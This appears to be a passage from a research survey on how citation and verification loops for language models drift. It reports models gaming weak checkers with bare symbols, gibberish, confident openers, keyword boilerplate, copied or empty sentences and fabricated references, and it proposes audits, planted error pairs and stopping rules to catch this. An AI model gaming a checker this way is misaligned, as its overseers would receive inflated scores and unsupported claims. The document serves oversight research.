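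The researchers then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers, its precision rose from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent. But when it was used to train another model, it did worse than the original checker. Its scores matched GPT-4o's for about 450 steps, then jumped, while GPT-4o's eventually fell steeply. The model being trained had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted these answers. Accuracy never exceeded 55.6 percent, and training eventually collapsed. GPT-4o is a credible standard because its judgments matched people's almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000 answers.

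A test on ordinary answers is unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because ordinary answers are not single braces. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote 13 kinds of trick answer and tried them on many checkers. The fine-tuned checker accepted bare symbols 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the original. It accepted wrong answers with a confident opening, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, 35 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the original. Although the original was also vulnerable, the model never exploited this during training.

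Checkers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1 percent of the attempts in each main category. When it served as the second checker in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the difference did not grow. TRUE also outputs only a verdict, which is mildly reassuring for START. But a mathematics checker compares a short answer with an answer key, and different tricks may work on a model that compares a sentence with a passage.

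Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which tricks for fooling the checker would spread first during training. They multiplied how often the model produced each trick before training by how often the checker accepted it, and this product was a better predictor than either factor alone. Once the first trick appeared in most answers, a different one that the checker accepted even more often could replace it.

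The tricks took over only on hard questions, where a successful one was often the only rewarded answer in its group and so had a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues also had to put the tricks into the model's earlier training examples, because the model almost never produced them on its own, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. Models may therefore discover the use of bare symbols only rarely, and only with long training. But models already overstate sources, so they would not need to discover that habit in a citation loop.

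A system can exploit a checker's blind spots without retraining the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved a model by rewriting its prompt. The checker gave high scores for particular keywords, and the system produced a prompt that made every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. This resembles topical overlap, since the right vocabulary earned credit without adding content. The checker had agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on the full set.

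### A repeated loop with an answer key

None of these experiments used START's rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. Rajput and colleagues came closer. In their loop, a cheap student model answers mathematics questions, a checker accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger teacher model replaces the rejected ones. The student then trains on the replacements. The researchers used the answer key only outside the loop, to measure the true error.

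With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o mini as the checker, the checker's estimate of the error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3 percent over the rounds. The true error rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent, while the rate for a student that never trained stayed near 13 percent. The teacher had replaced every rejected answer, so most of the delivered errors were presumably wrong answers that the checker had accepted.

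This is strong evidence that a checker can miss a model's decline, but not that the student learned to exploit the checker. The student got worse at mathematics because it trained only on questions it had failed, with answers in another model's style. As these examples accumulated, they broke the format of its output until every answer was wrong. Rajput and colleagues saw the same damage with three teachers and with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though each run used a single random seed. START is less exposed to this problem because it trains on answers that the model wrote and the checker accepted.

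The loop did not show a rising blind-spot rate either. The increase from 12 to 55 percent came from comparing untrained students of different sizes. The differences among the three largest, which had up to 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error, so the increase may level off. The increase is still a reason to recheck a checker as the model improves.

Stronger checkers caught most of the errors that a weaker one missed. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 percent of a 7-billion-parameter student's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5 and 9 percent. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15 percent of the correct ones.

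### The predicted error floor

Rajput and colleagues had hoped to test a prediction about loops that work. Let *q*₀ be the share of the student's answers that are wrong at the start, and β₀ the checker's blind-spot rate. Wrong answers that the checker accepts then make up a share *q*₀β₀ of all answers. The loop trains only on rejected answers, so nothing directly corrects the accepted errors. If training removes every detectable error and leaves the rest alone, the delivered error settles at a floor:

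$$\varepsilon_\infty = q_0\,\beta_0$$

A student that is wrong 30 percent of the time, with a checker that accepts 40 percent of its errors, would reach a floor of 12 percent. Spillover lowers the floor:

$$\varepsilon_\infty = q_0\,\beta_0-\gamma\,q_0\,(1-\beta_0)$$

If removing detectable errors also removes half as many blind-spot errors (γ = 0.5), the floor in the example drops from 12 to 3 percent. Both formulas ignore the teacher's own mistakes. Results from the damaged student could not test either formula, because the prediction is about a student whose detectable errors decline.

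The researchers therefore turned to their simulated classification task, where the checker accepts everything in one fixed region, covering 70 percent of the inputs, and judges carefully elsewhere. At the start, the student was wrong 43.8 percent of the time and the checker accepted 76.4 percent of its errors, so without spillover the delivered error could not fall below 33.4 percent. It ended lower, at 24.9 percent with corrections alone (γ was about 0.83) and 29.6 percent when the student also trained on accepted answers.

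Accepted errors became less common in both versions but made up a larger share of the errors that remained. By the end, 30.4 percent of the student's answers were wrong in the first version and 35.6 percent in the second, and the checker was accepting about 82 or 83 percent of those errors, up from 76 percent. Its own estimate of the delivered error stayed below 5 percent. An audit should report both the number of accepted errors and the blind-spot rate, because the rate can rise while the number falls.

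In simulations with blind-spot rates that started between 19 and 96 percent, the final error ranged from 9 to 36 percent. The error has a floor largely because of the simulations' design, in which errors in the blind region never become training examples. Real blind spots depend on what the model writes and can shift as it learns, so the size of the floor in a real loop is unknown.

Rajput and colleagues also simulated two remedies. The first uses several different checkers and rejects an answer if any one of them rejects it. With four checkers whose blind regions were independent, the final error fell from 25 to 14 percent, but each answer required four checks. The second remedy checks a random sample against the truth and trains on the mistakes found. Auditing 40 percent of the items lowered the error only to 22 percent, because most of the audits went to inputs on which the checker was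 already accurate.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit of using four checkers, because real checkers tend to share weaknesses, as the nearly identical mix of errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' two checkers suggests. Requiring all four to accept an answer also increases false rejections. If each checker independently rejects 10 percent of good answers, together they reject 34 percent. In a citation loop, these extra rejections could add to the pressure to copy.

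### Models that check their own answers

Some loops use the same model to write and to check, which adds the risk that the model will accept its own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. The researchers also had each model judge the others' wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds of a model accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had made the error itself.

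The model then went through a loop of five turns, in which it received its own verdict and explanation and answered again. For 87.67 percent of the questions it initially got wrong, the model accepted a wrong answer at least once. This cumulative share can only rise with more turns, and the loop involves no retraining, so the rise is not evidence of learning. However, the loop did fail to correct mistakes, and average accuracy fell from 41.20 to 38.58 percent.

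Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again did not help much, because in 79 percent of the wrong cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A more elaborate repair, MirageCheck, rechecks accepted answers in three steps:

1. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, and turns any disagreement into a neutral question about the image.
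2. In a fresh prompt, it answers that question from the image with both earlier answers hidden.
3. It decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first.

With this repair, cumulative false acceptance fell to 42.72 percent and final accuracy was 41.27 percent. The repair prevented the decline but barely improved on the first answers. False acceptance rose in three of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, all with MedGemma. Final accuracy was lower with the repair in seven combinations. On one dataset, the share of right answers that the models rejected rose from 15 to 31 percent with the repair.

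A citation checker could use the same idea. Suppose a statement claims that exercise explains a difference, but the passage only suggests that it may. The checker could first assess from the passage alone how certain the explanation is, and only then look at the statement. START avoids part of the problem by using a separate checker, TRUE. GenDiE scores its own sentences, so it is closer to the arrangement Jin and colleagues tested.

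### Rewards for citation and support

The best evidence from training with a reward for supported text comes from an experiment by Pham and colleagues. Their model learned to copy, and the copied share of its text nearly doubled in the first half of training. This happened partly because the method credits whole answers, so every sentence in a highly rewarded answer becomes more probable. Among the sentences whose probability the method would change, it would make 72 percent of the copied ones more probable, along with 75.5 percent of the supported ones in the model's own words and 59 percent of the empty ones, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. START also selects whole answers, so it cannot single out the well-written sentences either.

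When Pham and colleagues discouraged copying, the exploitation shifted toward empty sentences. Their share rose from 21.5 to 67.4 percent with a penalty for copying, and to 28.5 percent with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither habit depends on the checker making more mistakes. In a separate dataset labeled by humans, 1.9 percent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 percent of the others. The error rate in the model's own sentences also fell in the median setting, so this experiment shows no sign that unsupported claims spread. The model exploited what the reward left out, much as the medical model exploited gaps in its rubric.

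Fabricated references are a more worrying possibility. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared 12 openly available models from three families at successive stages of training. The models answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine from memory. On questions whose sources exist but are rarely cited, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8 percent before any fine-tuning to 56.7 percent at the final stage.

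Much of this rise occurred because the models cited more often. The untrained models gave a reference in 5 to 21 percent of their answers, compared with 76 to 84 percent for the final versions. Most of the increase also came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The odds of a fabricated reference were 10 times their original level after that stage and 17 times after preference optimization, and they did not rise further in the last stage.

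Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the fine-tuned models' answers higher than the untrained models' in 86 percent of pairs, mainly because they contained more citations. A checker that never looks up references could therefore reward fabrication. But the study's main registered prediction, that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure sources, failed. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because none of the comparisons changed the reward during training. START's task also differs because its documents are in the prompt and TRUE reads them.

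Some evidence points the other way. *ReFIne* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for referring back to earlier sections of its own reasoning. A model could exploit this reward by inserting stock references everywhere, but Claude Opus judged that 91.8 to 98.0 percent of the references made real use of the section they named. This was measured only once, after training, so it cannot show a trend, and the judge was itself a language model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* cites earlier research in which weaker models successfully supervised stronger ones, and argues that an imperfect checker need not spoil training. It also notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning for citation assumed that the checker had to be large or specialized.

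### Amount and kind in a citation loop

As training went on, models exploited a weak checker's errors more often, but exploitation of a strong checker grew little or not at all. Models less often found new kinds of exploits, and they did so after hundreds of training steps against a vulnerable checker or when a penalty blocked the shortcut they were already using. START's three rounds give a model few chances to discover a new exploit, so the more likely danger is that it will make its existing errors more often.

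TRUE looks like a weak checker because its accuracy on the *AttributionBench* datasets ranged from about 55 to 87 percent, with supported and unsupported statements weighted equally. But its errors on answers to Reddit questions, the kind that START trains on, differ from those of GPT-4o mini, the weak checker in the medical and scientific runs. GPT-4o mini mostly gave credit where the panel would not, while TRUE mostly rejects statements that are supported. Training on such verdicts therefore gives a model little reward for unsupported statements and much more for avoiding wording that TRUE rejects. The risk that false acceptance will grow is greater for text like ExpertQA's, where TRUE accepted far more of the unsupported statements.

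## Which independent checks would detect drift?

TRUE's scores cannot reveal drift in a loop that filters with TRUE. An independent check has to make different mistakes, so it should be a different model trained on different data, or not a model at all. AlignScore is a different model from TRUE but was trained on several of the same datasets, so it is only partly independent. Both might accept a sentence that drops the word "may" from the source's claim.

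A check also loses its independence if researchers use it to choose training examples or adjust the filter, since the model can then learn that check's mistakes too. Labels and test sets for detecting drift have to stay out of training.

### Human labels in every round

The most direct check is to have people read a sample of statements from each round and label each one as having full, partial or no support. This can reveal any blind spot, including one nobody thought to look for. The reading takes time, and the readers also make mistakes.

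*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared trained human raters with GPT-4o on about 11,000 cited statements from 45 systems. When the raters worked from scratch, they found no support for 35 percent of the statements, while GPT-4o found none for 18 percent. They chose the same label as GPT-4o 56 percent of the time. One typical GPT-4o error was labeling a sentence partially supported when it only shared the passage's theme. On a second set of topics, the raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. The labels probably swayed the raters, though the change of topics may also have affected agreement. People checking for drift should therefore not see the checker's verdict or which round of self-improvement produced a statement.

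The human labels contained errors. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original rater about a third of the time. Some raters had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. At least some statements need a second rater so that researchers can measure how reliable the labels are.

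Researchers should report the shares of statements with full, partial and no support separately. The TREC scores give half credit for partial support, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the same scoring for the next year's evaluation. Suppose 60 percent of a model's statements have full support, 20 percent partial and 20 percent none, and two rounds later the shares are 50, 40 and 10 percent. The score is 0.70 both times, although the share with full support has fallen by a sixth.

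How many statements does each round need? For two independent samples, the standard formula is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two shares to tell apart are p₁ and p₂, and n is the number of statements per round. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Annotators found partial support for about 18 percent of START's statements. Telling 18 percent from 25 percent would require 7.85 × (0.148 + 0.188) / 0.07², or about 540 statements per round. START's annotators graded only 30 answers.

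That number assumes independent statements, but statements from the same answer tend to share faults. Survey researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + ρ(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of statements per answer and ρ is the correlation between them. *GYROval* (2026) applies the same correction to tests of language models. With five statements per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the sample grows to about 970. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, which would require a sample nine times as large. Taking one statement from each of 540 answers avoids the problem. Using the same questions in every round also helps, because some questions are harder to answer with good citations than others. If the results for a question have a correlation of 0.3 between rounds,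 comparing them question by question removes 30 percent of the variance.

Rater mistakes further increase the number of statements needed. Suppose raters recognize 80 percent of the partially supported statements and wrongly label 10 percent of the others as partially supported. A real rise from 18 to 25 percent then appears as a rise from 22.6 to 27.5 percent, and detecting it takes about 1,220 statements. Giving raters clear instructions and practice could save more work than any statistical method.

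Blind-spot rates are harder to measure because only statements without full support count. At the rate implied by START's human grades, about 130 of 540 statements would lack full support. If the checker accepted a quarter of those, the estimate would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The sample must also include statements that the checker rejected, because a sample of accepted answers shows how many errors reach the training data but not what share of all errors the checker accepts.

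At two minutes per statement, 540 labels take 18 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a research group, but enough to make people look for ways to use fewer labels.

### Correcting a large automatic sample

A small human sample gives a vague answer. In an example from *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), 100 labels put the share of acceptable answers at 73 percent, with a plausible range from 65 to 82. An automatic checker can label thousands of answers, but its average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the human sample to subtract the checker's average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

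$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j-Y_j\big)$$

In this formula, p̂ is the share of the large sample that the checker accepts, and *m* is the number of statements with human labels. For each labeled statement, Ŷ is 1 if the checker accepts it, and Y is 1 if people find full support for it.

Suppose the checker accepts 66 percent of 5,000 statements. On a separate random sample of 300, it accepts 204 (68 percent), while people find full support for 231 (77 percent). The checker is 9 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 66 + 9, or 75 percent. The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the checker is. Even TRUE could supply the automatic labels for a loop that it filters, because the human labels provide the independent check.

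The gain in precision depends on how closely the checker tracks the human labels, and with a poor checker the simple formula does worse than the human labels alone. A tuned version multiplies the checker's verdicts by a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\lambda\,\hat p+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j-\lambda\hat Y_j\big)$$

With λ = 1 this is the simple formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the checker. The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), and Chen and colleagues derive the weight that makes it most precise. The table applies their variance formulas to a model with 76 percent of its statements fully supported. The weaker checker accepts 79 percent of the supported statements and 25 percent of the others, as in the earlier example of how TRUE's errors could offset each other. The stronger checker accepts 95 percent and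 10 percent, respectively.

| Method, with 300 human labels and 5,000 automatic ones | Margin of error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 points | 300 |
| Weaker checker, simple formula | ±5.3 points | 245 |
| Weaker checker, tuned (λ = 0.41) | ±4.3 points | 386 |
| Stronger checker, tuned (λ = 0.77) | ±2.8 points | 872 |

With a checker like the weaker one, the method saves less than a quarter of the labeling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that no correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

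Detecting drift requires human labels from the round being checked. Reusing the checker's error rates from an earlier round requires less labeling, but it can miss a decline in support when those error rates have also changed. Suppose full support falls from 76 to 70 percent by the third round, while the weaker checker's blind-spot rate rises from 25 to 36 percent. The checker still accepts 66 percent of the statements, so a correction based on the old error rates still puts full support at 76 percent.

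The older Rogan–Gladen method, which uses the checker's two error rates to correct its results, makes this reuse especially tempting. It is also less precise. With fresh labels and the weaker checker in the table, its margin of error would be 9 points. It works worst when the checker accepts supported and unsupported statements at similar rates, as TRUE did on ExpertQA.

The statements to label also have to be chosen at random. Researchers may prefer to label the cases on which two checkers disagree, but the formulas above do not allow for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists newer versions of the formulas for cases where people choose which statements to label as they go.

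### Test pairs with one planted error

A random sample contains few examples of any particular error. Researchers can instead write pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that a passage supports only one statement in each pair. The pairs below use the earlier passage: "Among 2,000 Danish office workers, those who cycled to work reported less back pain, and exercise may explain the difference."

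| What changes | Supported version | Unsupported version |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | Exercise may explain why the cyclists reported less back pain. | Exercise explains why the cyclists reported less back pain. |
| A number | The study covered 2,000 Danish office workers. | The study covered 20,000 Danish office workers. |
| An added claim | The cyclists reported less back pain. | The cyclists reported less back pain and better sleep. |
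| The passage | The cyclists reported less back pain. | The same sentence, citing a passage about the same workers' travel times. |

Before training, the researchers run the checker on the pairs. The share of unsupported versions it accepts is its blind-spot rate for each kind of error, and the share of supported versions it rejects is its false-rejection rate. With 200 pairs for each kind of error, each rate has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. The pairs take a few days to write, and the test would supply the missing evidence on how often checkers accept dropped hedges. It also directly measures how often the checker ranks an unsupported version above the supported one, an error similar to the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues measured.

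A checker that never changes will give the same verdicts on the pairs after every round, so later tests have to involve the model. One way is to put each passage in the model's prompt and compare how probable it finds the two versions:

$$d=\log p(\text{unsupported version}\mid\text{passage})-\log p(\text{supported version}\mid\text{passage})$$

If the average *d* for hedges rises from round to round, the model is moving toward overstatement. The shorter version of a pair usually has an advantage, but that advantage is the same in every round. For the pairs that change the passage, researchers compare the probabilities of the two citations. They can also have the model answer questions from the test passages and count how often it drops the hedge. They can then plant the same errors in the model's latest answers and run the checker on them to see whether the model's new style makes errors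 harder to spot.

The pairs also help predict which errors will enter the training data. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model produced each of 14 tricks by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product *exposure*. They recorded their predictions before training. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs, and was the model's most frequent trick in only two.

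Suppose people find that 8 percent of a citation model's statements drop a hedge, 1 percent give a wrong number and 12 percent cite an irrelevant passage. If the checker accepts 60, 80 and 5 percent of these errors respectively, then 4.8 percent of all statements contain a dropped hedge that the checker accepts, compared with 0.8 percent for wrong numbers and 0.6 percent for irrelevant passages. Dropped hedges are the main concern, even though irrelevant passages are more common and the checker accepts a larger share of wrong numbers.

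Exposure measures how many false acceptances enter the training data, but not whether they will spread. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30 percent of the time and the model's answers in general 26 percent of the time, and the trick did not spread. This fits the selection rule, under which an error spreads only if its acceptance rate exceeds the overall pass rate. In a loop that accepts 90 percent of statements, hedge errors with an acceptance rate of 60 percent should fade. Researchers therefore need to measure both rates. The evidence is narrow because it comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model doing mathematics.

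Planted errors may not resemble real ones. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer its own citations over randomly shifted copies, citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 41.6. They attribute the drop to the difference between random shifts and the model's natural mistakes. A good set of pairs would start from errors that human raters had found in the model's answers. Even then, the pairs would cover only the kinds of error that someone has already noticed.

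### Removing or changing the cited passage

Another check asks whether the answer depends on the passage it cites. SelfCite uses this as a training reward, but in a loop like START's it could serve as a test. Chuang and colleagues define two scores for a statement *r*, where *C* is the full set of passages and *E* the cited part:

$$\text{drop}=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E),\qquad \text{hold}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)$$

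Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −12 with all passages, −20 without the cited one and −13 with only the cited one. The drop is 8, so the model needed the cited passage, and the hold is −1, so that passage alone was nearly enough. If the drop were close to zero, the model could have written the statement from memory or from another passage, without using the cited one.

This test is good at finding citations that match only the topic, and it needs no human labels, but it requires computing each statement's probability three times. A correct citation can also produce a small drop, because another passage may report the same fact. The trained model's biases affect the probabilities it computes, so a frozen copy of the original model should compute them as well.

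Like SelfCite's reward, the test misses overstatement, because an overstated sentence still depends on its source. Changing the passage instead of removing it would help. Researchers could give the model one version saying that exercise "may explain" the difference and another saying that it "explains" it. The model's sentences should differ, and if it writes "explains" both times, it is ignoring the hedge. Tests that swap names, including the one in REFO, already work this way, but "I don't know" answers and refusals need to be counted separately.

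### Judges from other model families

Language models make many of the same mistakes as one another, so even a strong model from another company is a flawed substitute for human raters, although it costs little and can read every statement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judge in a citation loop is usually stronger than the model in training, so it will probably overrate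 that model too.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on entailment, which is the task of a citation checker. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. To express how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Panels of people did about twice as well. The most similar pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

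When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. But this figure overstates the danger for citation, because people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. Also, in about half of the shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, which a citation checker would treat as a reason to reject.

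Thakur and colleagues found the same overlap on real citations. For statements where GPT-4o and a human rater had disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B's judgments mostly matched GPT-4o's.

Automatic judges do better at comparing averages. In both years of the TREC evaluation, the judge ranked whole systems much as people did, although its scores for single topics often differed from theirs. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS 120B can stand in for human raters when the aim is to rank systems. Ranking the rounds of a loop as if they were systems works only if the judge is about equally wrong about each round, but a drifting loop may produce more of the errors that judges overlook.

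For detecting drift, the share of the filter's false acceptances that a judge rejects matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. Researchers can measure this share on the human labels. Suppose 130 statements lack full support and TRUE accepts 32 of them. A judge that rejects 24 of the 32 is useful for monitoring, while one that rejects only eight misses most of the errors the loop could spread, even if it catches most of the other 98. With a good judge, researchers could track something like Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate between human audits. They should keep the same version of the judge, since an update could look like drift.

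### Cheap warning signs

Some side effects of drift are simple to count on every answer in every round:

- *Citations per sentence.* A rise suggests padding. When Chuang and colleagues trained SelfCite without correcting for length, the cited text per statement grew from 84 to 153 tokens and citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With the correction, it grew to 106 tokens and F1 rose to 71.5.
- *Copied wording.* The share of an answer's text that appears word for word in its passages reveals copying, which false-citation counts miss.
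- *Answer length.* Shorter answers may mean that the model is leaving out whatever is hard to cite.
- *Correctness measured without the checker.* Exact match is one such measure, but researchers need to read it alongside answer length.
- *Hedges and numbers.* A program can count how often a passage contains "may" or "suggests" and the sentence citing it does not, and how often a sentence contains a number that its passages lack. Both counts include innocent cases, such as an age that the model worked out from two dates, but a steady rise is a reason to look closer.

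None of these signs shows that a citation is false. Copying and shortening can increase while false citations become rarer, as Pham and colleagues found. The signs can also stay flat while a model overstates its sources, because changing "may explain" to "explains" hardly affects length, copying or the number of citations. They are most useful for deciding where people should look. The self-internalization gap might also belong on this list, but no one has tested a version of it for citation.

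### A plan for three rounds

The following plan assumes a loop like START's and a budget of about 100 hours of reading.

Before the first round, the researchers:

1. set aside 600 questions with real retrieved passages, because invented documents are easier to cite;
2. run 200 test pairs of each kind on the checker;
3. have people label the warm-up model's answers, as described below, and use these labels to choose an outside judge.

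After each round, and before the next one starts, they:

1. have the model answer all 600 questions, and draw one statement at random from each of 540 answers;
2. mix in 60 statements that people labeled earlier, which hides the round from the raters and shows whether their standards have shifted;
3. have people label the 600 statements for support and name the error wherever support is incomplete, with a second rater for a fifth of them;
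4. run the filter and the outside judge on every statement, and combine the judge's verdicts with the human labels by the tuned formula;
5. repeat the test pairs and the passage changes on the new model, and update the warning signs.

Counting the warm-up, this comes to 2,400 statements. At two minutes each they take 80 hours, or 96 with the second rater.

The loop should continue only if the share that human labelers judged fully supported rose in the last round by more than chance would explain, and correctness did not fall. If full support fell, the researchers return to the best earlier model. If it stayed level while the checker's score rose, they also stop, because the only evidence of progress comes from the checker.

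This rule will sometimes end a loop that was still improving. With 540 statements per round, a one-sided test for improvement has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 6.5 points, so it would usually miss a gain of 3. That seems acceptable, since most of START's improvement came in the first round. The comparison should also include the best earlier round, or a loop could lose a few points each round without any single loss being large enough to detect.

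Full support can rise while one kind of error spreads, so the rule also needs to cover each kind of error. If dropped hedges rose from 16 of the 540 statements to 43, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers should pause the loop even if full support had risen. They would then change the filter, for instance by adding a separate test for hedges, and resume from the last model without the problem. Checking many kinds of error at once makes a false alarm more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction for this. A warning sign or the outside judge alone should not stop the loop, but either is a good reason to label another few hundred statements.

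Scores on the labels that researchers use to decide when to stop the loop will slightly overstate the chosen model's quality, because a round can win partly through luck in the sample. Researchers should base their published figure on new questions and new labels.
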